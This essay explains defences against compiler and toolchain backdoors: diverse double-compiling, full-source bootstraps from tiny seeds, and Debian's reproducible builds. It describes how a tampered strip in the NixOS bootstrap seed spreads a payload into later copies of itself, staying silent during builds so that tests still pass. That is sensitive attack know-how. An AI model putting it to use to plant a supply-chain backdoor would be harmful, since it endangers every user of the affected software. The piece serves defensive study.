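If stage 2 differs from *c_A*, at least one of the four conditions for a match is false, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. An attacker may have tampered with *c_A* or with its parent. The tester may have the wrong version of *s_P* or may have overlooked a setting. The compiler may write the date into its output. Wheeler mentions Java compilers that sorted part of their output by memory address, so the order could change from one run to the next. The trusted compiler may also have a bug that affects *s_P*.

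Someone then has to trace the differing bytes back to their cause, which can take a very long time for a large compiler. Wheeler had to do this repeatedly with compilers that nobody had attacked.

### The Tiny C Compiler

The 2005 demonstration used the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), a small, fast compiler that can compile itself. Fabrice Bellard developed it from his entry in a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Wheeler compiled an old version, 0.9.20, with GCC 3.4.3, then used tcc to build later versions up to 0.9.22. He treated the 0.9.22 binary as the suspect compiler and GCC as the trusted one.

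A few obstacles were easy to remove. Wheeler deleted some declarations in the old source that GCC rejected, since they affected only speed. The file format of tcc's support library includes the time of compilation, so he compared the library in an earlier format without it.

The files still differed after that, and one cause was a bug in tcc. x86 instructions can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four, and tcc tries to use the short form where it can. The line of source code that checks whether a constant fits relies on a conversion between number types, which tcc compiled incorrectly. The check therefore worked when GCC had compiled tcc but sometimes failed when tcc had compiled itself, and the compiler then chose the long form. Both forms have the same effect when they run, so the bug had done no visible harm here. Wheeler found the cause after a laborious search,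 then discovered that tcc's to-do list already mentioned it.

The other cause was that the compiler reserved 12 bytes for a type of number that occupies only 10 and never set the remaining two. Those two bytes held whatever the surrounding system had left there. For the constant zero, one version of the compiler wrote 12 zero bytes, and the other wrote 11 zero bytes followed by a nonzero byte.

Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, and DDC then reproduced the compiler and its library exactly. He extended the check to the original, unpatched version by treating it as the successor of the patched one, inspecting the small difference by eye and compiling once more.

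This was the first public demonstration that the method works on a real compiler. It provides little evidence that tcc was free of backdoors, because GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain. If that copy of GCC had inserted a backdoor into tcc, both sides of the comparison would have come from the same tampered compiler. Wheeler did not claim otherwise and called tcc a "simulated" suspect.

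### Two small Lisp compilers, one of them corrupted

For his dissertation, Wheeler also tested a compiler that contained the attack. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two compilers for a simple form of the language Lisp, a correct one and an "incorrect" one that attacks login programs and copies itself. Wheeler adapted them to Common Lisp, a more widely used version of the language, so that existing compilers could compile them. He used GNU clisp, an ordinary Common Lisp system, as the trusted compiler.

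The correct and corrupted compilers gave identical, correct output for a program that computes factorials. Both also reproduced themselves from the correct compiler's source and so passed the self-compilation test. Their output differed when they compiled a tiny login program that returns "This is the CORRECT login", because the corrupted compiler changed "CORRECT" to "INCORRECT".

DDC distinguished the correct binary from the corrupted one, since stage 2 was identical only to the correct binary. A listing of the differences shows about 270 added lines, including code that checks whether the input is the login program or the compiler itself. A legitimate compiler doesn't need to check for a login program, so in this case the differences also revealed the cause of the mismatch.

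The test confirms that DDC detects an attack that self-compilation misses. The attack was easy to diagnose, though, because the correct compiler's source fits on little more than a page and its output consists of readable symbols for a simulated machine. The same 270 lines would be harder to interpret in the machine code of a large compiler.

### GCC

The third test was meant to show that the method also works for a large compiler in everyday use. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to check the GCC binary that came with the Linux distribution Fedora. They failed, even with help from a Red Hat engineer, because Fedora hadn't recorded everything needed to repeat the build. Wheeler then built his own GCC binary, starting from Fedora's compiler, and tested that instead. The trusted compiler was icc 11.0, a commercial compiler from Intel.

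Wheeler settled on GCC version 3.0.4 because both the Intel compiler and Fedora's own GCC could compile it. The Intel compiler could not easily compile the source of versions 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2, and Fedora's GCC could not compile version 3.1.1.

Three more obstacles followed:

- GCC stored the name of the directory in which Wheeler had built it in the finished binary, so the second build had to use the same name.
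- The build instructions used an outdated form of the Unix command `tail`, which newer systems interpreted differently.
- The build was supposed to compile everything again in the second stage, but it skipped a support library called libiberty. The finished compiler was therefore a mixture of code from two different compilers.

Tracking down the libiberty problem was extremely time-consuming. GCC's documentation turned out to contain a hint, in a remark about a long-standing to-do item. Once Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, DDC produced seven files identical to the originals. The largest, the C compiler proper, was 6,247,750 bytes.

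Wheeler had made the binary himself, so the match does not show that the copies of GCC people were using were uncompromised. The test also left out the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system. He argued that Intel's compiler, icc, was independent because Intel was a separate company and was unlikely to have illegally copied code from GCC. Somebody could still have compiled an early version of icc with GCC, which he elsewhere advises testers to avoid. This did not matter for his purpose, which was to find out whether a match was achievable at all for a program of this size.

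The failure with Fedora's compiler shows that DDC depends on reproducible builds, which Wheeler describes on the web page as a precondition for the method. DDC can check a compiler only if somebody has already made that compiler's own build reproducible.

### Later uses

The first public use of diverse double-compiling by other people that Wheeler knows of was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler intended as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later using tcc as well, and got the same file every time. Wheeler welcomed this result but noted that three of the tests relied on GCC and that the distributions share many components, so a backdoor common to all versions of GCC could have affected all three tests.

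In a 2018 thesis, Skrimstad constructed an attack on the Go compiler and detected it using DDC with three different starting compilers. Niklas Rosencrantz (2023), in a master's thesis at the Swedish university KTH, applied DDC to an invented case in which a tampered compiler steals bitcoins. These theses extend the evidence to more programming languages and settings, but the attacks were again constructed, and DDC has not yet been credited with catching a real attacker.

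### Does DDC only move the trust elsewhere?

One objection is that the user now has to trust *c_T* instead of *c_A*, and that if *c_T* is reliable enough for this, the user could compile everything with it.

Wheeler replies that the trusted compiler may be unsuitable for daily work. It may produce slow programs or lack features that *s_P* does not need. More importantly, a user who replaced *c_A* with *c_T* would again depend on a single compiler with nothing to check it. In DDC, *c_T* checks *c_A*, so an attacker has to corrupt both, and the two corruptions must have exactly the same effect on the compiled source. If *c_T* had a different backdoor that affected the result, the mismatch would reveal the attack.

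The order of events also favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first, usually without knowing which compiler the defender will pick. To be safe, the attacker would have to corrupt many compilers, and each would have to preserve its own backdoor and insert the right one into all the others. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers, or write a simple one and keep it secret.

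The value of this depends on how different the compilers are, and Wheeler suggests several ways to increase the difference. Ideally, *c_T* shares no code with the suspect and was never compiled by any version of it. A compiler from long before the suspect existed is a good choice, provided the copy really is that old, because its developers could hardly have planned an attack on a program that did not yet exist. One can also run the test on another operating system and processor, or rewrite the source in an equivalent form before compiling it, for instance by renaming variables, so that a backdoor fails to recognise it.

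He concedes that in most cases passing the test is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one", so some trust is still needed. But the reply does answer the objection as stated, because corrupting two unrelated compilers in the same way is harder than corrupting one.

### Do independent programs share their faults?

A more technical objection comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They tested a method of making software reliable in which several people write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the result. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran such versions on a million test inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. A likely reason is that different programmers find the same parts of a task difficult.

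If independent programs share their mistakes, two compilers might share a flaw that DDC would miss. Wheeler accepts this for ordinary bugs, since the files match and the bug remains if both compilers mistranslate the source in the same way. But a backdoor that recognises a compiler and copies itself into it takes deliberate and clever programming, so two teams will not produce the same one by accident. Knight and Leveson also looked at failures over a huge range of inputs, whereas only one pair matters in DDC, *s_P* and *s_A*.

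This answers the objection for accidents. But the same attacker may still have tampered with both compilers, or both may have inherited the same tampering from a common ancestor. The experiment doesn't address that risk, which is why Wheeler advises using compilers with separate histories.

### Hardware and malicious source

A tampered processor could falsify the result of DDC. Running the test on a different type of machine reduces this risk. Some so-called hardware, such as a processor's microcode and the program that starts the computer, is really software, and a tester who has its source code can include it in the test. The same is true of the assembler, the linker and the operating system, if the tester treats them all as part of the "compiler".

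Wheeler also proposes applying the method to chips, but has not tried it. This would require a way to tell whether two chips are equal despite the small defects that real chips always have. It would also require the exact layout, which manufacturers often keep secret even from the chip's designers. And a match for one chip would not show whether the next one from the same factory also matches. On the web page, Wheeler describes a research project called A2, which showed that someone at a chip factory could add a backdoor as small as a single logic gate. He sees some hope in a 2019 X-ray technique that might map a whole chip without damaging it.

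As Wheeler acknowledges, DDC does not detect malicious source code, and neither does an ordinary rebuild. In 2016 programmers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls that report usage data to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says DDC could not typically detect this. With DDC, someone still has to read the source code, but they can do that instead of reading the machine code, which is much harder.

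Testers must also review both *s_P* and *s_A*. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds the self-copying code to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. The binary of version 3 can still contain the backdoor because version 2 compiled it, but a reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 finds nothing wrong. DDC doesn't help if the tester uses the source of version 2 as *s_P* without reading it. Stage 1 is then a malicious compiler, stage 2 contains the backdoor, and the comparison succeeds. The theorem remains true, but its assumption that *s_P* describes an accurate compiler is false. Wheeler says it is safest to apply DDC to every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

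Critics have objected to the word "fully" in the dissertation's title because of these conditions. Wheeler defends it by arguing that the real problem was the lack of any practical way to verify a compiler independently, and that DDC provides one. He also admits that he needed a different title from that of the 2005 paper, and that the new version covered compilers that do not compile themselves.

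### Formally verified compilers

A different approach is to prove mathematically that a compiler translates correctly. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. According to Wheeler, by 2009 Xavier Leroy and colleagues had written most of it in the language of Coq, a program for constructing and checking proofs, and had proved there that the assembly code it generates has the same meaning as the source program.

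DDC can confirm that a compiler's binary matches its source even when the source contains errors, as the tcc test showed. CompCert's proof rules out errors in the translation it covers, but it applies to the compiler as written in Coq. To get a program that runs, CompCert's developers convert the Coq code to OCaml and compile it with an ordinary OCaml compiler. A tampered OCaml compiler could add a backdoor at that step without affecting the proof. Wheeler therefore asks anyone who relies on a proof of the trusted compiler to provide both the proof and evidence that the compiler that runs is the one proved correct.

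CakeML, a verified compiler for a language closely related to Standard ML, narrows this gap. Its developers compiled the compiler itself inside a proof system, so their theorem extends to the resulting machine code, and no ordinary compiler has to translate CakeML's source. They still rely on the proof system, on the programs that turn the result into an executable file, and on the processor matching their mathematical model of it.

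Wheeler sees verified compilers and DDC as complementary. A verified compiler may lack many of the optimisations that make programs fast, because these are hard to prove correct. It doesn't need them to serve as the trusted compiler, since stage 1 can be slow, so one could use it to check a fast, unverified compiler. However, it must be able to compile the parent's source. If it supports only a subset of C, the source must stay within that subset or be rewritten to fit.

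## Tampered starting binaries: the 2026 NixOS experiment and building from tiny seeds

Diverse double-compiling checks one compiler at a time, but a Linux distribution contains thousands of other packages. Before its maintainers can build any of them, they need a compiler, a linker, a shell and a C library. These tools can't come from packages that haven't been built yet, so every distribution starts from existing binaries, called its bootstrap seed.

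In most distributions the seed is hard to identify, because the maintainers build each new compiler with the previous one, in a chain that goes back to the project's first binaries. NixOS has to declare its seed. Jansen (2025) explains why in a bachelor's thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*. Its package manager, Nix, lets a build use only programs from other Nix packages, and no package may depend on itself, even indirectly. For years the whole package collection, nixpkgs, was therefore built up from a single package of ready-made programs, which Nix downloaded and checked against a recorded hash. The maintainers had made those programs using nixpkgs itself, so Jansen likens the collection to a compiler that compiles itself.

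Suppose one program in that download is malicious. The seed belongs to the environment *e*, so a rebuilder who repeats *B(s, e)* fetches the same seed, compiles the same clean source, gets the same tampered file and reports a match. The recorded hash stops anyone from swapping the seed on its way to the user. But if the attacker changed the seed before the maintainers recorded the hash, the hash guarantees that every honest rebuilder receives the attacker's version, so adding more rebuilders doesn't help.

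### One altered program

Malka and colleagues turned this possibility into a working attack. Their attacker can replace one program in the NixOS seed, but cannot change any package's source or the recipe Nix uses to build it. The attacker might break into the machine that produces or publishes the seed, submit a legitimate-looking update to the seed, or persuade the maintainers to accept a new one. NixOS's *Bootstrap files*, the instructions for updating the seed, require the files to come from the project's own build service and name one developer who uploads them. This rule excludes files built on somebody's laptop, but the build service and the uploader must still be trusted.

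The seed contained roughly twenty programs, and Malka and colleagues altered strip, which edits finished binaries. They give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry the attack from one generation to the next:

1. The distribution has to use the tool before it has built the tool from source.
2. An existing copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
3. The modified copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

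strip meets all three because nixpkgs runs it by default at the end of each package build, including the build of binutils, the package that contains strip. Call the tampered copy in the seed strip 0. Nix compiles strip 1 from clean source, and at this moment strip 1 is clean. Then the build script runs strip 0 on the new files, as it does for every package, and strip 0 attaches a small payload to strip 1. When Nix later compiles strip 2, again from clean source, strip 1 does the same to it.

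The payload runs whenever someone starts a program that carries it, before the program's own code. If the program is strip, the payload copies itself into the files strip is about to process. In any other program, it does whatever the attacker wants. In the experiment it printed "You've been pwned!", except during Nix builds, when it printed nothing to avoid making a package's tests fail.

Nixpkgs builds binutils more than once between the seed and the final standard environment, which supplies the tools for all other packages. It does this partly to remove references to the seed. Nix records which packages need which others when they run, and according to these records the final environment doesn't need the seed, but its strip program still carries the payload.

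This attack is less fragile than Thompson's, which depended on certain lines of source code staying the same. The altered strip recognises itself by its file name and does not read source code. It can also affect more programs, because strip processes finished binaries from many languages, while a C compiler affects only programs written in C. David Maynor had suggested in 2004 that build tools other than the compiler might be the weak point, but he did not build an attack.

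### Almost every program in the installer

Malka and colleagues used the tampered seed to build the complete graphical NixOS installer for ordinary 64-bit PCs. The installer contains 1,199 package outputs and 3,799 programs that a user can start, 3,791 of them from the command line. When they started each of those 3,791 programs, the message appeared in 3,790, including the shell bash, the administration tool sudo and programs written in Rust and Go. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe skips strip.

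Every package built successfully. Malka and colleagues also ran the distribution's own functional tests, which start a virtual machine and imitate a user working with graphical applications or installing the system from scratch, and none failed. The tests check whether the software works, and the payload was designed not to break it, so the result mainly shows that ordinary quality control would not have detected the tampering.

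Anyone looking for this payload would have found it quickly, because it prints a message and sits in a part of the file named "payload". Malka and colleagues made it conspicuous on purpose, and infected everything to measure how far the attack could spread. They point out that a real attacker could infect only new copies of strip, perhaps for years, until the target program appeared. That seems right, but they did not test how long a quiet version would go undetected.

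The prototype also handles only some kinds of executable on one processor family and leaves shared libraries alone, which the researchers regard as a simplification rather than a real barrier. They tested it only on NixOS. Other distributions bootstrap differently and may not run strip by default, but the attack should work wherever an old copy of a tool processes its own replacement.

To find other possible carriers, Malka and colleagues went through the standard steps of a nixpkgs build and found close to forty seed programs that the build scripts call by name. One of them, patchelf, meets all three conditions. It corrects the paths where finished programs look for their libraries, and an old copy of patchelf does this to each new copy. The copying tools cp and install are plausible carriers, depending on how a package installs its files. The researchers ruled out make, sed and tar because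 they don't normally rewrite finished programs.

This last step underestimates the attacker. A malicious make runs during the build with permission to write to the build's files, so it could also change a finished program. The list therefore shows which tools could carry the attack most naturally, and a maintainer shouldn't treat the remaining seed programs as safe.

### Would existing checks have caught it?

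Malka and colleagues argue that neither reproducible builds nor DDC would detect the altered strip, though they didn't run either check against it. The claim about reproducible builds needs no experiment if the rebuilder uses the same seed, because the rebuild would contain the same payload. They argue that DDC replaces only the compiler, so the same tampered strip would process both binaries. Both would then contain the payload, and the comparison would find no difference.

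Programmers who discussed the paper online disagreed. One proposed exchanging strip as well:

1. Take the toolchain that the suspect distribution produced, including its strip.
2. On an unrelated system, build the same toolchain from source with that system's own compiler and strip.
3. Use the result to build the toolchain from source once more, and compare this last version with the suspect one.

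The tampered strip never processes the second and third toolchains, so they don't contain the payload and the comparison fails. The test needs two builds for the same reason DDC does. Different strip programs may process the same file differently, but the last build uses one that behaves as the distribution's source code specifies.

Wheeler described this extension in 2009. He had announced his dissertation on a mailing list for secure programming, and Gadi Evron remarked that the problem of trust continues beyond the compiler. Wheeler replied that it is "perfectly reasonable to redefine the word" compiler to cover parts of the environment, even the whole operating system. The tester then needs the source code of all those parts, a different trusted compiler that can handle it, and enough time. Evron answered that the tester would still have to trust the second system. Wheeler also faces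 this objection for ordinary DDC.

The critics are right about the method. Wheeler's theorem assumes that the trusted compiler translates the source accurately. If the tester counts strip as part of the compiler and uses the tampered copy on both sides, this assumption is false and the theorem does not apply. The test works if the tester uses an untampered strip on the trusted side. Malka and colleagues describe DDC in the narrower form in which Wheeler applied it to GCC, which would miss a tampered strip on the test machine.

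The wider test is harder than one commenter suggested by calling it trivial, and none of the critics reported having run it. Wheeler needed long searches to get matching files for a single compiler, and NixOS adds another difficulty. Nix keeps each package in a directory whose name contains a hash of everything that went into the build. Jansen explains that changing one package changes the directory names of all the packages that depend on it, and that Nix programs contain the directory names of the libraries they use. Changing the seed therefore changes names throughout the system, so two honest builds no longer match bit for bit. The tester would have to force the same names on both builds or ignore the names when comparing them.

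Another commenter objected to the statement that the attack continues whenever a tampered strip takes part in the rebuild, even if the compiler seed shrinks to a few hundred bytes. The commenter called this true by definition and beside the point, because a distribution that really builds everything from a tiny seed has no old strip to run. That is also correct, but a distribution could replace its prebuilt compiler and still download a prebuilt strip, so one has to check what each distribution actually starts from. The conference version of the paper does not contain the disputed statement, and it describes the Bootstrappable Builds project, which works on shrinking seeds, as addressing the problem "at its root".

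In the experiment, the infected file is a declared input to the build, so the recipe makes even a clean machine download it. Some readers saw only an ordinary computer virus on an infected build machine. The payload does spread like one, but a rebuilder can normally escape such a virus by using a clean machine.

### From hexadecimal digits to a C compiler

The most direct remedy is a seed small enough for a person to read in full. The usual seed comes from a project called stage0 and contains a program named hex0. The Guix distribution uses this seed, and its manual describes hex0 as a minimal assembler. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring spaces and comments.

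Guix's 2023 blog post *The Full-Source Bootstrap* shows part of the source of hex0. One line contains the digits 58, followed by notes that this is the instruction POP_EAX and that it fetches the number of arguments. Only the two digits end up in the program. The source is thus a list of the program's bytes with explanations beside them, and running the seed on this list produces a copy of the seed. Guix argues that the binary may therefore count as source. A sceptical reader can also convert the digits by hand or with an unrelated tool and compare the result with the seed.

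Each later program in the chain translates a slightly more convenient language, and people wrote it in the language that the previous program understands:

| Program | What it translates | What builds it |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | pairs of hexadecimal digits | the seed |
| hex1 | the same, with labels for places in the program | hex0 |
| hex2 | the same, with more kinds of label | hex1 |
| M0 | instructions with names, by way of simple macros | hex2 |
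| cc_x86 | a small part of C | M0 |
| M2-Planet | a larger part of C | cc_x86 |
| GNU Mes | the language Scheme, and by way of it more of C | M2-Planet |
| tcc | most of C | the C compiler in Mes |
| GCC | all of C and other languages | tcc, through older versions of GCC |

Without labels, a programmer who wants the program to jump to another place has to count the bytes in between, and recount them after every change. Labels and named instructions make it feasible to write a small C compiler by hand.

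Mes consists of a Scheme interpreter and a C compiler written in Scheme. M2-Planet only has to compile the interpreter, which then runs the C compiler directly from its source. This avoids the circular requirement of already having a C compiler that can compile a C compiler. tcc is the small compiler on which Wheeler first demonstrated DDC. Recent versions of GCC are written in C++, which tcc cannot compile, so the chain goes through old versions written in C. *bootstrapping journey*, a description of how the StageX project builds its toolchain, lists a sequence from GCC 4.0.4 to 13.1.0.

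Before M2-Planet could build Mes, a distribution that wanted to start from Mes needed a prebuilt Mes binary, so the Mes developers ran the DDC check that Wheeler describes on Guix, Nix and Debian. With the full chain, anyone can build Mes from the seed instead of trusting a prebuilt binary.

Engineers at the defence company Helsing examined the small seed byte by byte and describe the result in *Trusting trust - building Nix from a manually verified seed*. Their copy has 256 bytes. Linux uses 84 of them to load the program, and the other 172 are instructions. The instructions make five kinds of request to the operating system, such as opening, reading and writing a file. Helsing reports 121 checks without a failure. A backdoor like Thompson's would hardly fit, because his was more than eight times the size of the whole seed.

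However, the programs further up the chain are larger, and someone has to read their source too. Helsing continued the audit as far as the small C compiler, comparing each program with separate versions written in two assembly languages. The engineers found no backdoor and no unexpected requests to the operating system, but they found minor faults, including early assemblers that don't detect a missing input file. The audit stops well short of GCC, which is vastly larger, so for GCC the chain ensures only that the binary comes from the published source.

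### Distributions that start from the seed

According to the Guix manual, the distribution's earlier seed binaries totaled about 250 megabytes and were nearly impossible to inspect. In 2023, Guix replaced them on 32-bit and 64-bit PCs with a chain that begins with a 357-byte hex0 seed. Guix also replaced the shell and basic utilities in the early steps with versions written in Guile Scheme. These need a Guile interpreter, a much larger program than the seed, so 357 bytes is the size of the compiler chain's root, not of everything that runs during the build.

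NixOS followed in 2026. After the strip experiment became known, a commenter wrote that nixpkgs on PCs now starts from 181 bytes instead of a bundle of programs. The replacement itself is well documented. *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a chat log of the developers responsible for NixOS's standard environment, reports on 28 January that the change has been merged and that the old archives are gone for these platforms. A participant in the forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, where Jansen had presented the thesis, confirms the merge and adds that the change will take effect once the current round of test builds finishes.

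The seed's exact size is less certain. A hex0 seed of 181 bytes does exist, since the StageX project starts from one, but Helsing gives the size of the seed used by nixpkgs as 256 bytes. The sizes vary because the stage0 developers keep shortening the program and other projects adopt the new versions late. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), one developer thinks the seed has 256 bytes, then recalls that somebody has shrunk it to 190, and another says they still use the 357-byte version. The difference hardly matters for security, since a person can read 256 bytes as well as 181.

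Malka and colleagues attacked a revision of nixpkgs that still used the old bundle. On PCs, the new chain removes the prebuilt `strip` that they altered. The work for ARM and RISC-V processors was still exploratory in January 2026, so the attack remained relevant there.

The chain also does not cover every language. The NixOS developers note in the same chat that their Rust and Go compilers still start from prebuilt binaries. An independent Rust compiler called mrustc can avoid this, but its release at the time supported only Rust 1.74. Reaching the current version from there would mean building about twenty successive versions of the official compiler, and the number grows with each release. One developer describes mrustc as mostly a single person's project.

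Camlboot, which Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer published in 2022, does for OCaml what the stage0 chain does for C. According to Malka and colleagues, the project stacks several simple implementations of the language and then checks the result by diverse compilation. This also helps users of CompCert, which depends on an ordinary OCaml compiler.

The method also works outside distributions. Zakaria (2026) built a C++ toolchain for the build tool Bazel from the 357-byte seed and used it to compile an unmodified version of Abseil, a widely used C++ library. All 236 tests passed. These results show that the final compiler works for normal use, but they aren't evidence that it is free of backdoors, because the tests in the strip experiment also passed.

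### The kernel, the firmware and the processor

After the change to nixpkgs, one NixOS developer listed four things that a build still needs in a form other than source: the hardware with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a working copy of Nix, and the seed. Only the seed is easy for a person to read. A tampered kernel could give the build a different file from the one on disk, or change the output as the build writes it. A tampered Nix could do much the same. Helsing admits that its own work has this gap, since the Nix that runs its bootstrap came from an ordinary compiler that nobody had checked. Rebuilding Nix inside the new environment and comparing the two copies would close the gap.

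live-bootstrap removes the kernel from the list. Lamb (2025), in *Reproducible Builds in August 2025*, quotes its aim of getting from a minimal number of seeds to a complete operating system without manual steps. Jansen describes how it works. The computer starts directly from a disk that holds a seed of 512 bytes, part of which is padding, together with the source code of everything that follows. No operating system is running at this point. The chain first builds tcc, then uses it to build Fiwix, a small kernel similar to Linux, and switches to it. Under Fiwix it builds GCC, with GCC it builds Linux, and it then switches again. After each package, it compares the hash of the result with a stored one.

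Jansen extended live-bootstrap to build Nix and then use Nix to build a NixOS installation. The first part still runs only on 32-bit PC processors, so the chain has to switch to 64 bits partway through. Three complete offline runs each took between 17 and 18 hours in a virtual machine with twelve processor threads. The chain also succeeded on a laptop, except for the last step, which needed an internet connection. All the hashes in live-bootstrap still matched when Jansen used a different type of virtual processor from the one in the project's standard setup.

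Obtaining old source code was a persistent problem. Some files had disappeared from their addresses, and others had new hashes because the websites that generate them on request had changed. Jansen had to take some of these files from the NixOS project's store of prebuilt packages, using the recorded hashes to check that they were the right ones. Building from source depends on somebody preserving the source code, including that of compilers nobody otherwise uses.

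Few users will spend 17 hours on an installation, but Jansen suggests that reproducible builds could spare them the wait. If the installer image is fully reproducible, a few independent builders can run the long chain, and everyone else only has to compare hashes. A match would then be stronger evidence against tampering than it was in the strip experiment, because the rebuilders no longer share a seed that none of them can read.

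Jansen notes that the operating system used to prepare the disk could tamper with the files. Preparing the disk on several unrelated systems and comparing the copies can guard against this. Jansen considers malicious firmware the more realistic danger. It runs before the seed and stays in control of the machine, and no change to the software above it can prevent this. The same goes for the processor. *stage0 posix*, the project's own description, says that the chain now reaches down to the firmware, and invites hardware developers to continue "all the way down to transistors".

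## How Debian made its packages rebuild identically

Jansen's shortcut, in which a few people run the long build and everyone else compares hashes, works only if uncompromised builds of the same source produce identical files. For a long time, Debian's builds did not. In August 2015, Lamb (2015) told Debian's developers that nobody could yet build reproducible packages with the tools in Debian itself, because the necessary changes were still awaiting review in a separate repository.

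The practice came from projects that each had a single, high-stakes program to protect. In *a tale of several distros joining forces for a common goal* (2025), a talk at the large open-source conference FOSDEM, a speaker recalled that Bitcoin's developers made their software reproducible when the currency was worth about $4 billion. They feared that a backdoored copy would steal users' money and that they would be blamed. Mike Perry, Seth Schoen and others then did the same for Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for anonymous browsing, and got every bit of its roughly 50-megabyte binary to match across builds. The speaker also called Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance a huge motivation. *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!* (Cascadian and Lamb, 2025) gives such disclosures as the reason for starting the Reproducible Builds project.

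Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, held a brainstorming session on reproducible builds at Debian's annual conference in 2013. A distribution is harder to make reproducible than a browser because its maintainers package thousands of programs that other people wrote, each with its own build script. Still, Edge (2015) reported in *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* that more than 80% of Debian's packages built reproducibly by January 2015. Given what Lamb wrote seven months later, that figure must refer to test builds with modified tools, not to the packages people were installing. The rest of the work was fixing individual bugs. Levsen counted 4,347 fixed by May 2026, with 262 patches still waiting.

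### A date that changes the hash

Levsen's slide on the common causes of differing output lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice and then "all the rest". The password program from the beginning shows how a timestamp does its damage. Suppose its version message comes from this line of C:

```
printf("pwcheck 1.0, built %s\n", __DATE__);
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date. It stores the text `May  4 2026` on 4 May 2026 and `May  5 2026` the next day. A computer represents the digit 4 as the byte 00110100 and the digit 5 as 00110101, so the two compiled programs differ in a single bit. The linker then adds a build ID, a 20-byte value that also differs because it is computed from the contents. The two finished files have completely different SHA-256 hashes.

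The remedy is an environment variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which contains a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it use this time instead of the clock. Debian's build tools set it to the date of the latest entry in the package's changelog. If that entry dates from midnight (UTC) on 1 May 2026, the build amounts to this:

```
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1777593600 gcc -o pwcheck pwcheck.c
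```

| Build | Date stored in the binary | Hash of the binary |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, from the clock | `May  4 2026` | A |
| Tuesday, from the clock | `May  5 2026` | B, unrelated to A |
| Monday, with the variable | `May  1 2026` | C |
| Tuesday, with the variable | `May  1 2026` | C |

The program still prints a date, but it is now the date of the source rather than the build, which is probably more useful to someone reporting a bug. The programmer could also delete the date.

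This remedy works only if every tool that writes a date supports the variable, and people keep writing new tools. In April 2026, according to that month's Reproducible Builds report, Manuel Jacob was still adding support to binutils for the dates in static library headers. In July, according to that month's report, the project added build dates from towncrier, a program that compiles release notes, as a new category in its catalogue of known problems.

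### Other causes and their remedies

Several other causes are just as simple once somebody has found them:

| Cause | What gets into the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File order | the order in which the file system lists a directory | sort the names first |
| Locale and time zone | text encoding, alphabetical order, local times | use the same settings for every build |
| Parallelism | results in the order in which simultaneous tasks finished | sort the results, or run the tasks one at a time |
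| Host details | user and group numbers, file permissions, hostname, processor type | write fixed values or leave them out |

File order is easy to overlook because it usually stays the same on one computer. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains that ext4, a common Linux file system, lists files by a hash of their names, Apple's APFS lists them alphabetically, and tmpfs, which keeps files in memory, lists them in the order they were created. The archiving programs tar and zip store files in the order they receive them. A developer can therefore build a package repeatedly with the same result, while someone who rebuilds it on a different file system gets a different result.

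Build paths take more work. Debuggers need to know which source file an instruction came from, so compilers store the file's full path, and a program built in /home/alice/project differs from the same program built in /home/bob/project. The better fix is for the compiler to substitute a neutral path as it writes its output, because removing the path afterwards isn't enough. Lunar (2015), in a comment on *A status update on Debian's reproducible builds*, explained that the tool debugedit overwrote the paths but did not re-sort a table whose order depended on them, so the original directory still affected the output. Here too, each tool needed its own fix. According to Reproducible Builds' *yaskkserv note*, programs partly written in assembly language kept storing the path until a November 2022 change for GCC 13.

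Random identifiers sometimes get into a package by accident. The alarm clock program GNOME Clocks stopped being reproducible in a new version because the tool that converted its sound files gave each one a random serial number. Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report says Jeremy Bicha fixed this by switching to a different converter.

In other cases, programmers added the randomness on purpose. Some Rust programs are built with random bytes that they use as a secret when arranging data in tables. An attacker who knew the secret could choose inputs that all land in the same place and slow the program down. But kpcyrd, a developer in the Reproducible Builds project, pointed out that most users get these programs ready-made from a distribution. They then all have the same secret, and an attacker can read it in the download. Choosing the random bytes when the program starts would keep them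 out of the download and remove this difference between builds.

When developers discussed making the signatures of a Rust encryption library deterministic, Wheeler warned that naive ways of removing the randomness can reveal the private key (summarised in Lamb 2026, a draft of the project's May report). Developers usually avoid this problem by keeping signatures out of the files that people compare.

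For the remaining differences, Debian uses strip-nondeterminism, a program that removes known kinds of variable data from finished files. It can rewrite those files, as strip can, so rebuilders have to trust it as part of the toolchain.

### Finding the difference between two files

Hashes can show that two builds differ, but not where. The project's comparison tool, diffoscope, locates the differences by unpacking both files and any archives inside them, then converting binary formats into text that it can compare line by line. For two .deb files, it may trace the difference to a single date in a manual page.

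Diffoscope can't always identify why two builds differ. Patrice Duroux, who was preparing the game Lix for Debian, could not get it to pass reprotest, a program that builds a package several times under different conditions. According to a reply on a Debian mailing list (2025), diffoscope showed that the two executables had different build IDs. Duroux then asked on a forum for Lix's programming language and learned that the ID seemed to come from the linker. But the linker computes the ID from the program's contents, so a different ID usually results from some other difference in the program.

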